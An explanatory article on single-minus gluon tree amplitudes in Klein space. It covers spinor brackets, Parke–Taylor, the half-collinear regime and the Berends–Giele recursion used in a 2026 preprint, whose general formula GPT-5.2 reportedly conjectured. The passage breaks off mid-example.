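# How GPT-5.2 generalized the single-minus gluon amplitude formula from three to six gluons to any number

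## What is a gluon amplitude, and why do physicists look for short formulas?

Gluons are the massless particles that carry the strong nuclear force, which binds quarks into protons and neutrons. In February 2026 the physicists Alfredo Guevara, Alexandru Lupsasca, David Skinner and Andrew Strominger published a formula with OpenAI, where Lupsasca also works and for which Kevin Weil signed. It describes an interaction that textbooks treat as impossible, in which one gluon spins one way about its direction of motion and all the others spin the opposite way. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) showed that the amplitude, the number governing this interaction, need not be zero when the momenta line up in a special way called half-collinear. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), the physicists first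 worked out the cases of up to six gluons by hand and got very complicated expressions. GPT-5.2 Pro then shortened those expressions for a restricted range of momenta, found a pattern and conjectured a formula for any number of gluons. An unreleased OpenAI model proved the formula after about 12 hours of reasoning.

### Amplitudes and helicity

Quantum theory predicts only the probability of each possible outcome of a collision. For each set of incoming and outgoing particles, physicists calculate a complex number called the scattering amplitude. Its absolute value squared gives the probability, up to standard factors, and physicists use this to calculate the collision rates that experiments measure. *Scattering Amplitudes* (Elvang and Huang, 2013) is a review devoted to these amplitudes. An amplitude depends on the momentum of every particle, where "momentum" means four numbers, the energy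 and the three components of ordinary momentum.

An amplitude also depends on the helicity of each gluon. A gluon spins about its direction of motion in one of two senses, which physicists write as plus and minus. *The SAGEX Review on Scattering Amplitudes, Chapter 1* (Brandhuber, Plefka and Travaglini, 2022) points out that all observers agree on a gluon's helicity. This is because a gluon has no mass, so it moves at the speed of light and nobody can overtake it. Someone who overtook a particle with mass would see it moving backwards with the same spin, so the sign of its helicity would flip. The February preprint is about single-minus amplitudes, in which one gluon has minus helicity and all the rest have plus.

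By convention, physicists treat all n gluons as outgoing, counting an incoming gluon as an outgoing one with its momentum reversed and its helicity flipped. The same six-gluon expression therefore describes two gluons turning into four and one gluon turning into five.

### Why the diagrams get out of hand

The textbook way to compute an amplitude is to draw Feynman diagrams, in which lines represent particles and vertices are the points where the lines meet. For each diagram, physicists multiply together one factor for each vertex, one for each internal line and one for the spin state of each external particle. They then add up the results for all the diagrams (Weinzierl, *Feynman Diagrams*, 2025).

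A diagram without closed loops is a tree. In a tree, the momenta of the external particles determine the momentum on every internal line, so physicists can evaluate it with basic algebra. A loop leaves one momentum undetermined, so they have to integrate over all its possible values. When the force is weak enough for this expansion to work, trees give the leading part of the answer and loops add corrections. The February result applies only at tree level.

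Even tree diagrams are hard to calculate for gluons. Photons carry no electric charge and do not attach directly to one another, but gluons carry the charge of the strong force, called color, so three or four of them can meet at a vertex. The smallest textbook case is two gluons scattering into two. There are three ways to split four gluons into two pairs, and each gives a diagram in which one pair joins the other through an intermediate gluon. In a fourth diagram, all four gluons meet at a single point. *Pfaffian Diagrams for Gluon Tree Amplitudes* (2018) lists these four diagrams, which already contain 35 terms when written out in full.

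Brandhuber and colleagues tabulate how the number of tree diagrams grows. Counting incoming and outgoing gluons together, their figures are:

| Gluons in total | Tree diagrams |
|---|---|
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 25 |
| 6 | 220 |
| 7 | 2,485 |
| 8 | 34,300 |
| 9 | 559,405 |
| 10 | 10,525,900 |
| 11 | 224,449,225 |

Going from four gluons to five multiplies the count by about 6, and going from ten to eleven multiplies it by about 21. The factorial, the product 1 × 2 × 3 × … × n, grows by a factor of only 11 from ten to eleven. This agrees with *A First Course on Twistors, Integrability and Gluon Scattering Amplitudes* (2010), which states that the count grows faster than the factorial.

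The number of diagrams is only part of the difficulty, because the individual diagrams also get longer. Dixon (1996), in *Calculating Scattering Amplitudes Efficiently*, identifies three causes: too many diagrams, too many terms in each one, and too many kinematic variables, which can be combined into arbitrarily complicated expressions. Computers can do much of the work, but Elvang and Huang note that evaluating the diagrams numerically is sometimes unrealistically slow. It can also be inaccurate, since individual diagrams may become enormous at momenta where their sum does not, and subtracting huge numbers from each other leaves large errors.

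Physicists need amplitudes with many external particles to search for rare processes in collider data. For example, when two top quarks decay entirely into quarks, a detector records six jets of particles, but ordinary strong-force collisions also produce six jets. Dixon describes this background as completely swamping the top signal. To find the rare process, physicists have to know the rate of the common one, which they calculate from its amplitudes.

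### Color ordering

The February preprint relies on two changes of notation, one for color and one for momentum, that make these calculations far smaller.

Each gluon carries one of eight color labels, and each label has a fixed 3 × 3 matrix. At tree level, the full n-gluon amplitude is a sum over the cyclic orders of the gluons, which are the different ways to arrange them around a circle. Each term is a color factor multiplied by a color-ordered amplitude. The color factor is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the product of the gluons' matrices, multiplied in the chosen order. Moving the last matrix to the front doesn't change the trace, so only the cyclic order matters. The color-ordered amplitude contains all the dependence on momentum and helicity and doesn't depend on color. A power of the coupling constant, which sets the strength of the force, multiplies the whole sum.

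There are (n − 1)! cyclic orders, which gives 6 color-ordered amplitudes for four gluons and 120 for six, but each is much simpler than the full amplitude. Only diagrams that can be drawn flat, without crossing lines and with the gluons around the edge in the given order, contribute to it. For the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the diagram that pairs gluon 1 with gluon 3 drops out, which leaves three of the full amplitude's four diagrams (*Scattering Amplitudes in Gauge Theories*, 2014). The remaining expressions also have a simpler structure. An internal line carrying the combined momentum of two gluons contributes a division by the square of that momentum, and in a color-ordered amplitude those two gluons must be neighbors. For five gluons in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, the amplitude can include a division by (p₁ + p₂)² but not by (p₁ + p₃)².

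Symmetry then removes most of the remaining cases. Five gluons have 2⁵ = 32 assignments of plus and minus helicity, but flipping every helicity at once or rotating the labels around the circle gives nothing new. Dixon finds that four color-ordered amplitudes are left: all plus, one minus, two adjacent minuses, and two non-adjacent minuses. An identity expresses the last of these in terms of the third. By the standard argument, the all-plus and single-minus amplitudes vanish, so only the amplitude with two adjacent minuses has to be calculated.

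### Momenta as pairs of spinors

The other change of notation starts from the fact that gluons have no mass. Arrange the four components of a momentum in a 2 × 2 matrix, with E − p₃ and −p₁ + ip₂ in the first row and −p₁ − ip₂ and E + p₃ in the second. Its determinant is E² − p₁² − p₂² − p₃², the square of the momentum in the sense of relativity. For a massless particle this is zero. As Elvang and Huang remind their readers, a 2 × 2 matrix with zero determinant is always the product of two vectors with two components each. In symbols,

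p = λλ̃

which means that the entry in row a and column b is the a-th component of λ times the b-th component of λ̃. The two vectors λ and λ̃ are called spinors.

Two spinors combine into a single number by a simple rule. For u = (u₁, u₂) and v = (v₁, v₂), let

[uv] = u₂v₁ − u₁v₂.

Swapping u and v changes the sign of the result, which is zero exactly when one spinor is a multiple of the other. Physicists write ⟨ij⟩ for the result with the λ spinors of gluons i and j, and [ij] for the result with their λ̃ spinors.

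Some small numbers show what the brackets are good for. Let gluon 1 have λ = (1, 3) and λ̃ = (2, 4), and let gluon 2 have λ = (1, 1) and λ̃ = (1, 5). Then

⟨12⟩ = 3·1 − 1·1 = 2 and [12] = 4·1 − 2·5 = −6.

The momentum matrix of gluon 1 has rows (2, 4) and (6, 12), and that of gluon 2 has rows (1, 5) and (1, 5). Both have determinant zero, as they should. Their sum has rows (3, 9) and (7, 17), with determinant 51 − 63 = −12. That is 2 × (−6), and the agreement holds in general:

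(p₁ + p₂)² = ⟨12⟩[12].

So wherever a Feynman diagram calls for a division by (p₁ + p₂)², one can divide by two brackets instead, and the brackets often cancel against others in the numerator. (Signs vary between authors. Guevara and colleagues and Elvang and Huang use the relation as it stands here, while Dixon and Brandhuber and colleagues define [ij] with the opposite sign.)

The spinors λ and λ̃ in this example are real and chosen independently of each other, which is not possible in ordinary spacetime. There, λ̃ is the complex conjugate of λ, up to a sign, so ⟨12⟩ and [12] always have the same size. Real, independent spinors belong to Klein space, a spacetime with two dimensions of space and two of time, where Guevara and colleagues do their calculation.

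### The Parke–Taylor formula

In 1986 Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor published an expression for the color-ordered tree amplitude of any number of gluons when exactly two of them have minus helicity:

A(1⁺, …, r⁻, …, s⁻, …, n⁺) = i⟨rs⟩⁴ / (⟨12⟩⟨23⟩⋯⟨n1⟩)

Here r and s label the two minus gluons. The denominator is the product of the angle brackets of neighboring gluons around the circle, ending with the pair n and 1. The i in front is the square root of −1 and comes from a convention. The formula contains no square brackets. It leaves out the coupling constant and the color factors, and it applies only when the n momenta add up to zero, as conservation of momentum requires.

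The formula takes a minute to evaluate. Writing each λ as (1, z) makes ⟨ij⟩ equal to zᵢ − zⱼ. Suppose four gluons have z = 4, 2, 1, 0, and the first two are the minus gluons. The four neighboring brackets are 2, 1, 1 and −4, and the numerator is 2⁴ = 16, so the amplitude is −2i in these units. Adding a fifth gluon with z = −1 to the end of the list replaces the bracket −4 with two new ones, 1 and −5, and the amplitude becomes −1.6i. Each additional gluon adds one bracket to the denominator, so there are eleven brackets at eleven gluons, where the full amplitude has more than 224 million diagrams.

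The four-gluon case is short enough to show how so much can cancel. The factors for the gluons' spin states contain arbitrary reference vectors, which affect the individual diagrams but not their sum. Dixon picks these vectors so that two of the three color-ordered diagrams vanish. The remaining diagram gives a lopsided fraction with both kinds of bracket in it:

−i⟨12⟩[34]² / ([12]⟨14⟩[14])

Conservation of momentum relates angle brackets to square brackets, for example through ⟨23⟩[34] = −⟨21⟩[14]. After a few such substitutions, all the square brackets cancel, leaving the Parke–Taylor formula for n = 4. It isn't apparent from the original diagrams that this cancellation will happen for n = 4, let alone for every n.

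Parke and Taylor had results for small numbers of gluons and, according to *Recent Progress in Perturbative Quantum Field Theory*, conjectured the general formula rather than deriving it from the diagrams. Extrapolating from a few hard cases to all n was therefore respectable practice in this field 40 years before GPT-5.2 did it.

Physicists call these two-minus amplitudes maximally helicity violating, or MHV. The name reflects the belief that tree-level amplitudes with fewer than two minus gluons are zero.

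### What a short formula is worth

Theorists prize short formulas mainly as clues to a better description of the physics, though they are also quicker to compute with. If millions of diagrams add up to one fraction, the diagrams are probably a bad description of what is going on. The Parke–Taylor formula has been such a clue. Edward Witten transformed the MHV amplitudes to twistor space, an alternative to ordinary spacetime that Roger Penrose had proposed, and found that each of them is nonzero only on a straight line there. Brandhuber and colleagues say this finding led to closed formulas for all the tree amplitudes of a related theory, and to a new kind of diagram in which entire MHV amplitudes serve as the vertices. Nima Arkani-Hamed of the Institute for Advanced Study, quoted in OpenAI's announcement, says that textbook methods in this area often give terrible-looking expressions for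 quantities that turn out to be simple, and that the simple version often starts the search for the structure behind it.

In the February preprint, Lupsasca and his coauthors were looking for a clue of this sort rather than for collider predictions, since their amplitudes are nonzero only in Klein space or for complex momenta. Lupsasca explained their thinking in a Hacker News comment on 13 February 2026. MHV amplitudes look very complicated when computed naively, yet the short Parke–Taylor formula describes them. Guevara had derived a complicated expression for the closely related single-minus amplitudes, and the group hoped to find the counterpart of the Parke–Taylor formula for them. Lupsasca wrote that they believed one should exist but had failed to find it despite significant effort.

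This argument from analogy was reasonable, since the two families belong to the same theory, are both at tree level, and differ in the helicity of one gluon. But the analogy didn't show what the formula would look like. The Parke–Taylor denominator is a product of angle brackets, all of which are zero in the half-collinear regime. The denominator is therefore zero too, and the expression has no direct counterpart there. Any short formula for the single-minus case would have to use square brackets, which don't appear in the Parke–Taylor formula.

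## Why was the single-minus amplitude thought to be zero, and when is it not?

The textbook proof that single-minus tree amplitudes vanish is a short counting argument that holds for almost every choice of momenta. The February preprint is about the exceptions, where one step of the proof divides by zero.

### The counting argument

Each external gluon contributes a polarization vector to a Feynman diagram. This vector has four components, like a momentum, and describes the gluon's spin state. In spinor form, Guevara and colleagues write the vectors of the minus gluon 1 and of a plus gluon a as

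ε₁⁻ = √2 λ₁r̃ / [r̃1] and εₐ⁺ = √2 rλ̃ₐ / ⟨ra⟩.

The reference spinors r and r̃ are arbitrary and drop out of the final sum, so physicists choose whichever pair kills the most terms.

An amplitude is a number with no direction, so every vector in a diagram has to pair with another vector in a dot product. When two vectors have the product form λλ̃, their dot product is half the angle bracket of their first spinors times the square bracket of their second ones. For two plus gluons, the dot product of the polarization vectors contains ⟨rr⟩, the bracket of a spinor with itself, which is zero. For the minus gluon and a plus gluon, it contains ⟨1r⟩, which becomes zero if one chooses r = λ₁. With this choice, all the polarization vectors are orthogonal to each other, so a term can be nonzero only if each of them pairs with a momentum.

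Each term has too few momenta to pair with all the polarization vectors. The momenta in a numerator come from the vertices. A three-gluon vertex supplies one, and a four-gluon vertex supplies none. A tree with n external gluons has n − 2 vertices if they are all three-gluon vertices, and fewer otherwise, so there are at most n − 2 momenta for n polarization vectors. With four gluons, for example, at most two polarization vectors can pair with momenta, so at least two must pair with each other, which gives zero. The same happens in every term of every diagram, for every n.

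This argument does not apply to MHV amplitudes because they have a second minus gluon. If gluon 2 also has minus helicity, the dot product of its polarization vector with that of a plus gluon contains ⟨2r⟩. Choosing r = λ₁ turns this into ⟨21⟩, which is usually not zero.

### Where the argument breaks down

The choice r = λ₁ also changes the denominators. The polarization vector of each plus gluon now has ⟨1a⟩ underneath, so if ⟨1a⟩ is zero for even one of them, the choice is not available. Any other choice of r brings back nonzero dot products between the minus gluon and the plus gluons, and then the counting proves nothing. (The all-plus amplitude has no such problem. Its polarization vectors are orthogonal for any r, so one can simply pick an r that isn't parallel to any gluon's λ.)

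The amplitude could still be zero at these momenta even though the proof fails there, so it has to be calculated. According to Guevara and colleagues, an induction on the number of gluons shows that the amplitude can be nonzero only where every ⟨ij⟩ is zero, not merely one ⟨1a⟩. The diagrams are also delicate there because an internal line carrying the momentum of gluons i and j contributes a factor of 1/(pᵢ + pⱼ)², and (pᵢ + pⱼ)² = ⟨ij⟩[ij] is now zero too.

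### Klein space and the half-collinear regime

Momenta like these are of no interest in ordinary spacetime. For real momenta there, λ̃ is the complex conjugate of λ, up to a sign, so [ij] is zero whenever ⟨ij⟩ is. Each spinor of gluon i is then a multiple of the corresponding spinor of gluon j, so the two gluons travel along the same line. If every ⟨ij⟩ is zero, all the gluons travel along one line, and the amplitude has no angles to depend on.

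Klein space removes the link between the two spinors. In the momentum matrix of ordinary spacetime, the imaginary unit appears only next to p₂. Replace ip₂ by a real number q, and the whole matrix becomes real, with determinant

E² + q² − p₁² − p₃².

Two squares now have a plus sign and two have a minus sign, corresponding to two dimensions of time and two of space. A real matrix with determinant zero is a product of two independent real spinors, λ and λ̃. All the λ spinors can therefore be parallel while the λ̃ spinors point in different directions.

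Guevara and colleagues call this the half-collinear regime: ⟨ij⟩ = 0 for all i and j, with no condition on [ij]. Here is an example with three gluons. Give each of them λ = (1, 2), and let

λ̃₁ = (−3, −4), λ̃₂ = (2, 1), λ̃₃ = (1, 3).

The λ̃ spinors add up to zero, so momentum is conserved. Every angle bracket is zero, yet [12], [23] and [31] all equal −5.

In the preprint's coordinates, λ = (1, z) and λ̃ = ω(1, z̃), with z, z̃ and ω real, so ⟨ij⟩ = zᵢ − zⱼ and [ij] = ωᵢωⱼ(z̃ᵢ − z̃ⱼ). Together, z and z̃ give a gluon's direction. Each runs around its own circle, so the possible directions in Klein space form a torus instead of the sphere of ordinary spacetime. Half-collinear gluons have the same z, so they lie on a single circle of the torus. They can be anywhere on that circle, with any ω that conservation of momentum permits.

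### The exception everyone knew about

Three gluons had been an accepted exception to the vanishing rule for a long time. If three massless momenta add up to zero, then (p₁ + p₂)² = p₃² = 0, so ⟨12⟩[12] = 0, and the same holds for the other two pairs. It follows that either all three λ spinors are parallel or all three λ̃ spinors are. Ordinary spacetime makes both true at once, and the amplitude vanishes. In Klein space the first can hold without the second, and there the single-minus amplitude is

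[23]⁴ / ([12][23][31]),

leaving out the coupling constant and a factor of i. This is the Parke–Taylor formula with square brackets in place of angle brackets.

The counting argument fails for this amplitude because ⟨12⟩ and ⟨13⟩ are both zero. Otherwise, having three polarization vectors and only one momentum would force the amplitude to vanish. The exception was therefore already visible at n = 3, but physicists treated it as a peculiarity of that case. They also used the amplitude heavily, even though it vanishes in every real collision. Brandhuber, Pichini and colleagues (2026) point out in *$\mathcal{N}=4$ single-minus superamplitudes and dual superconformal symmetry* that three-gluon amplitudes are the starting point for the BCFW recursion, a standard method for building large tree amplitudes from smaller ones.

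Conservation of momentum alone forces three gluons to line up. With four or more gluons, half-collinear momenta are only a small subset of those that conservation of momentum allows, and the single-minus amplitude is exactly zero outside that subset.

### How a sum of zero can leave a spike

If the amplitude were finite on this slice and zero everywhere else, it would have no physical effect. Particles never have perfectly sharp momenta. As Witten explains in *Perturbative Gauge Theory As A String Theory In Twistor Space*, one predicts what happens to real wave packets by multiplying the amplitude by each particle's momentum distribution and integrating. A finite value on an infinitely thin slice adds nothing to that integral.

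The delta function δ(x) is zero except at x = 0, where it is so tall that the area under it is still finite and nonzero (1 by the usual convention, 2π in the preprint). The single-minus amplitude is a number times delta functions, so wave packets in Klein space that overlap the slice get a finite contribution.

The delta functions come from a detail of the Feynman rules that people usually leave out at tree level. For an internal line with momentum p, the rules call for division by p² + iε instead of p², where ε is a small positive number that goes to zero at the end of the calculation. A toy sum shows why this matters. Take 1/b₁ + 1/b₂, and suppose conservation of momentum forces b₂ = −b₁. The two terms cancel for every b₁ except 0, where neither makes sense. With the iε in place, the sum is

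1/(b + iε) + 1/(−b + iε) = −2iε / (b² + ε²).

For ε = 0.01 this is about −0.02i at b = 1 and −200i at b = 0. Making ε smaller makes the peak narrower and taller, while the area stays at −2πi. In the limit, the sum is zero for every nonzero b and has a spike at b = 0.

Flipping one sign gives 1/b₂ − 1/b₁, and conservation of momentum now forces b₂ = b₁. The two terms cancel exactly, including their iε parts, so there is no spike. Guevara and colleagues use the general version of this identity, which says that when a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 0, the sum a₁/(b₂ + iε) + a₂/(b₁ + iε) reduces to a spike at b₁ = b₂ = 0 multiplied by the sign of a₁ plus the sign of a₂. The sizes of a₁ and a₂ don't matter. In the gluon calculation, the a's correspond to square brackets and the b's to squared momenta, so square brackets appear in the final answers only through their signs.

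Brandhuber, Pichini and colleagues stress that in Klein space every tree amplitude, including the MHV amplitudes, has such spikes at half-collinear momenta. Most also contain an ordinary fraction made of brackets, and physicists usually quote only the fraction. In the single-minus case the fraction is identically zero, so only the spikes remain. This also explains why the BCFW recursion did not produce these amplitudes in twenty years of use. The method discards the iε at the outset and works by finding isolated points where an internal line's denominator vanishes. At half-collinear momenta the denominators vanish everywhere, so there are no isolated points.

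It is less clear whether the amplitudes are also nonzero for complex momenta. Guevara and colleagues mention complex momenta alongside Klein space in their abstract, but in a footnote they say only that they believe the amplitudes exist for such momenta. Brandhuber, Pichini and colleagues write that the amplitudes do vanish for complex momenta, as the old statement says, because the spikes appear only when the momenta are restricted to real values. The preprint works out only the Klein space case, so it is safer to read the result as applying there.

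### The stripped amplitude

Since the delta functions are the same for every single-minus amplitude with n gluons, it makes sense to split them off. In the coordinates above, with gluon 1 as the minus gluon, Guevara and colleagues write the full amplitude as

𝒜ₙ = i²⁻ⁿ · A₁…ₙ · δ(z₁ − z₂) δ(z₁ − z₃) ⋯ δ(z₁ − zₙ) · δ²(λ̃₁ + λ̃₂ + ⋯ + λ̃ₙ).

The first n − 1 delta functions make all the z's equal, which is the half-collinear condition. The last factor is a product of two delta functions, one for each component of λ̃, and imposes the rest of momentum conservation. Together they impose n + 1 conditions. Momentum conservation alone always imposes four, so three gluons need no extra conditions, while six gluons need three.

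The remaining factor, A₁…ₙ, is the stripped amplitude, which contains everything specific to the interaction. Multiplying a gluon's λ by some number and dividing its λ̃ by the same number leaves its momentum unchanged, but multiplies the amplitude by a power of that number that depends on the gluon's helicity. In other coordinates, the formula has an extra factor to account for this rescaling, but that factor equals 1 in the coordinates used here.

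For three gluons, one can work out the stripped amplitude from the old formula. Conservation of momentum makes [12], [23] and [31] equal. Call their common value b. The old formula then gives b⁴/b³ = b. It also comes with four delta functions for momentum conservation. Two of them are the δ² above. The other two require (z₂ − z₁)λ̃₂ + (z₃ − z₁)λ̃₃ to be zero, and rewriting them as δ(z₁ − z₂) δ(z₁ − z₃) costs a division by |[23]|, by the same rule that makes δ(5x) equal to δ(x)/5. What is left is b/|b|, the sign of b:

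A₁₂₃ = sg₁₂,

where sg₁₂ is +1 if [12] is positive and −1 if it is negative. In the numerical example b is −5, so the stripped amplitude is −1. Exchanging the λ̃ spinors of gluons 2 and 3 turns it into +1. Making the momenta ten times larger changes nothing.

With more gluons, the stripped amplitude still depends only on signs, but some are signs of brackets between sums of λ̃ spinors. It stays constant as the momenta vary and can jump only when one of these brackets passes through zero.

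### What Witten found in 2003

The half-collinear condition appeared in the literature more than twenty years before the preprint. Witten was studying amplitudes in twistor space, where each gluon corresponds to a point. He conjectured that an amplitude is nonzero only if all of these points lie on a curve of degree

d = q − 1 + l,

where q is the number of minus gluons and l is the number of loops. An MHV tree amplitude has d = 1, which is a straight line. An all-plus tree amplitude has d = −1, and since no curve has negative degree, it vanishes. For a single-minus tree amplitude d = 0. A curve of degree zero is a single point, so all the gluons sit at the same place in twistor space and all their λ spinors are parallel. This is exactly the condition ⟨ij⟩ = 0.

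Witten was even working with two time dimensions in that part of the paper, but he took the condition that every ⟨ij⟩ is zero as a reason for the amplitudes to vanish. Under that condition, every dot product pᵢ · pⱼ is also zero. He argued that this is impossible for a nontrivial amplitude with four or more gluons, because such amplitudes depend on those dot products. He made an exception for three gluons. His argument leaves out the square brackets, which remain nonzero when the dot products vanish, and an amplitude can depend on their signs.

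Guevara and colleagues also cite *On the Tree-Level S-Matrix of Yang-Mills Theory* (2004), in which Roiban, Spradlin and Volovich turned Witten's idea into a one-line formula that they believed contained every tree amplitude of the theory. The formula sums over curves of degree 1 to n − 3. Under the paper's rule relating degree to helicity, single-minus amplitudes have degree 0, so the sum leaves them out.

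Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), a roundup of AI results in science, traces the key insight behind the preprint to these two papers, including the idea that the half-collinear regime is worth investigating. That is too generous. Witten identified where a single-minus amplitude would have to live and then concluded that for four or more gluons nothing lives there. The step from "only at this point" to "nonzero at this point" was new in 2026. (Who took it is a matter for the later section on the division of labor.)

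### What the preprint corrects

OpenAI describes the textbook conclusion as "too strong", which is about right. The counting argument is valid for generic momenta, meaning momenta without special alignments, and Guevara and colleagues repeat it in their paper before pointing out that it doesn't cover the other cases. They reject the claim that single-minus tree amplitudes with four or more gluons are zero for all momenta.

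A later calculation supports the correction for four gluons. *Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS$_4$* (2026) studies a simplified version of the gluon theory in a curved spacetime, where one singular term reproduces the flat-spacetime amplitude. This term vanishes for generic momenta, but when all the ⟨ij⟩ are zero, it becomes singular and, with the iε prescription, gives exactly the preprint's single-minus amplitude.

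Specialists still teach that single-minus tree amplitudes are zero, with a caveat. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (Miller, 2026) opens with a table that lists them as zero except for three gluons, and later reviews the proof that they vanish. A footnote adds that they are not identically zero but distributional (made of delta functions) in a spacetime with two time dimensions. The footnote shows that Miller knew of the new result and still chose to list the amplitudes as zero. That choice is sensible for most purposes, because the assumption fails only at half-collinear momenta.

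## How were the cases of three to six gluons worked out?

The three-gluon amplitude follows from an old formula, but nobody had one for four or more gluons in the half-collinear regime. Guevara and colleagues calculated these amplitudes with a version of the Berends–Giele recursion, which Frits Berends and Walter Giele published in 1988. The recursion gives the same result as adding all the Feynman diagrams, with much less repetition.

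### Reusing the small pieces

Feynman diagrams for many gluons share many parts. In a six-gluon calculation, gluons 1 and 2 merge into a single line in many diagrams, and evaluating each diagram separately means calculating that merger every time. Berends and Giele calculate it once, using a building block called the current, which is the sum of all tree diagrams in which a run of neighboring gluons merges into one internal line.

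*Multi-Parton Amplitudes in Gauge Theories* explains how to build the current of a run of gluons from the currents of shorter runs. The current's outgoing line starts at a vertex where three or four lines meet, and each of the other lines at that vertex carries the current of a shorter run. The current of gluons 1, 2 and 3 therefore has three contributions. Gluon 1 can join the current of 2 and 3, the current of 1 and 2 can join gluon 3, or all three gluons can meet the outgoing line at a four-gluon vertex. The calculation starts with single gluons and works up through pairs and triples to longer runs. At the end, the outgoing line becomes the last gluon, and the current becomes an amplitude.

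A current on its own has no physical meaning. According to *Berends-Giele currents for higher derivative gauge theories* (2026), it depends on arbitrary choices that drop out only in the finished amplitude. But currents are easy to compute with. According to *Unitarity and On-Shell Recursion Methods for Scattering Amplitudes* (2008), a computer can use them to evaluate amplitudes for around 15 particles in reasonable time, while ordinary Feynman rules become impractical by hand beyond five. The recursion still produces very long expressions, according to the same work, though Feynman diagrams produce worse ones.

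For single-minus amplitudes, the recursion gets simpler. If the minus gluon is the one left for the end, all the merging gluons have plus helicity. Their currents are then the same as in self-dual Yang–Mills theory, a simplified version of the gluon theory that has only three-gluon vertices. Write F₁…ₘ for the current of gluons 1 to m with its direction removed, and set F = 1 for a single gluon. Then for three gluons

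F₁₂₃ = ( [1,23] F₂₃ + [12,3] F₁₂ ) / (p₁₂₃² + iε).

Here [1,23] is the bracket of λ̃₁ with λ̃₂ + λ̃₃, and p₁₂₃ is the total momentum of the three gluons. Each term joins a left part to a right part at a vertex, which contributes a square bracket, and the division accounts for the outgoing line. Longer runs work the same way, with one term for each way to cut the run in two.

### The version in the preprint

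Guevara and colleagues rewrite this recursion using only signs, with no fractions or delta functions. This works because half-collinear gluons all have the same λ in the preprint's coordinates. The total momentum of gluons 2 and 3 is then λ(λ̃₂ + λ̃₃), which is also the momentum of a massless particle. Any group of gluons can therefore be treated as a single gluon whose λ̃ is the sum of the group's λ̃ spinors, so sg₁,₂₃ stands for the sign of [1,23].

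The recursion uses two functions, V and V̄. For a list of three gluons they are

V₂₃₄ = sg₂₃ Θ(−[2,34]/[23]) · sg₃₄ Θ(−[23,4]/[34]),

V̄₂₃₄ = sg₂₃ Θ(+[2,34]/[23]) · sg₃₄ Θ(+[23,4]/[34]).

The step function Θ(x) is 1 for positive x and 0 for negative x. A longer list has one such factor for every gap between neighbors. Each factor depends on whether two brackets have the same sign. The first is the bracket of the two neighbors, and the second is the bracket of everything to the left of the gap with everything to the right. V is nonzero only if the two brackets have opposite signs in every gap, and V̄ only if they have the same sign in every gap. When either function is nonzero, it equals the product of the signs of the neighbors' brackets, so it can only be +1, −1 or 0.

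A list of two has only one gap, and the two brackets there are identical, so V₂₃ = 0 and V̄₂₃ = sg₂₃. A list of one has no gaps, and both functions equal 1.

The next ingredient is the preamplitude Ā, a whole number assigned to a run of neighboring gluons. It is 1 for a single gluon and 0 for a pair. For a longer run, it is calculated from all the ways to cut the run into three or more consecutive parts. Each way is called an ordered partition and is written with bars between the parts, as in 2|3|4. For each partition, V is evaluated with the parts as its entries and multiplied by the preamplitudes of the parts. The preamplitude of the whole run is minus the sum of these products. Three gluons can only be cut into three single gluons, so Ā₂₃₄ = −V₂₃₄.

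The stripped amplitude A₁…ₙ is a similar sum. Leave out gluon 1 and cut the list 2, …, n into consecutive parts in every possible way, this time allowing one or two parts as well. For each partition, multiply V̄ − V by the preamplitudes of the parts, then add up the results. With three gluons, only 2|3 contributes, and

A₁₂₃ = V̄₂₃ − V₂₃ = sg₂₃.

Since [23] = [12] for three gluons, this agrees with the result from the old formula, sg₁₂.

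### Where the step functions come from

The functions V and V̄ look arbitrary, but both come from the iε in the propagators. Appendix A of the preprint extends the identity behind the two-term spike from two fractions to any number. Suppose that a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ = 0, and consider the sum

a₁/((b₂ + iε)(b₃ + iε)) + a₂/((b₁ + iε)(b₃ + iε)) + a₃/((b₁ + iε)(b₂ + iε)).

Putting everything over a common denominator shows that this is zero for ordinary values of the b's. When all the b's vanish together, there can be a spike only if a₁, a₂ and a₃ all have the same sign. The spike for three positive a's is the opposite of the spike for three negative ones. To prove this for any number of fractions, Guevara and colleagues take a Fourier transform, which turns each 1/(b + iε) into a step function of time. The whole sum becomes the derivative of a product of step functions, so its integral depends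 only on the product's values at the two ends.

Appendix B applies the identity to the currents, with squared momenta as the b's and products of square brackets as the a's. The a's all have the same sign exactly when V is nonzero. The appendix then shows that a current is a sum over ordered partitions. Inside each part, all the gluons have parallel λ spinors, and the preamplitude gives the size of the spike there. A chain of Parke–Taylor denominators connects the parts. The last step is to multiply the current by the squared momentum of the outgoing line and let that squared momentum go to zero, which makes the line a real gluon and leaves V − V̄ for the chain.

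Guevara and colleagues say that solving this recursion is equivalent to summing the Feynman diagrams but "slightly simpler". The five- and six-gluon cases show that this modest description is fair for formulas worked out by hand.

### Four gluons in full

There are four ways to cut the list 2, 3, 4 into consecutive parts:

- 23|4 and 2|34 each contain a pair, whose preamplitude is zero.
- 234 as a single part gives V̄ − V = 1 − 1 = 0.
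- 2|3|4 has three single gluons, whose preamplitudes are all 1.

Only the last one contributes, so

A₁₂₃₄ = V̄₂₃₄ − V₂₃₄.

Conservation of momentum simplifies the two composite brackets. Since λ̃₃ + λ̃₄ = −λ̃₁ − λ̃₂, and the bracket of a spinor with itself is zero,

[2,34] = −[21] = [12].

In the same way, [23,4] = −[14] = [41].

To get rid of the step functions, note that Θ(x/y) is 1 if x and y have the same sign and 0 otherwise, so it equals (1 + sg x · sg y)/2. Multiplying by sg y gives (sg y + sg x)/2, because the square of a sign is 1. With a minus sign inside the step function, the result is (sg y − sg x)/2. Therefore

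V̄₂₃₄ = ¼ (sg₂₃ + sg₁₂)(sg₃₄ + sg₄₁),

V₂₃₄ = ¼ (sg₂₃ − sg₁₂)(sg₃₄ − sg₄₁).

Each product has four terms when multiplied out. In the difference, sg₂₃ sg₃₄ and sg₁₂ sg₄₁ cancel, while the other two products add up:

A₁₂₃₄ = ½ (sg₂₃ sg₄₁ + sg₁₂ sg₃₄).

This is equation (30) of the preprint. To evaluate it, take

λ̃₁ = (−3, −6), λ̃₂ = (1, 0), λ̃₃ = (1, 1), λ̃₄ = (1, 5),

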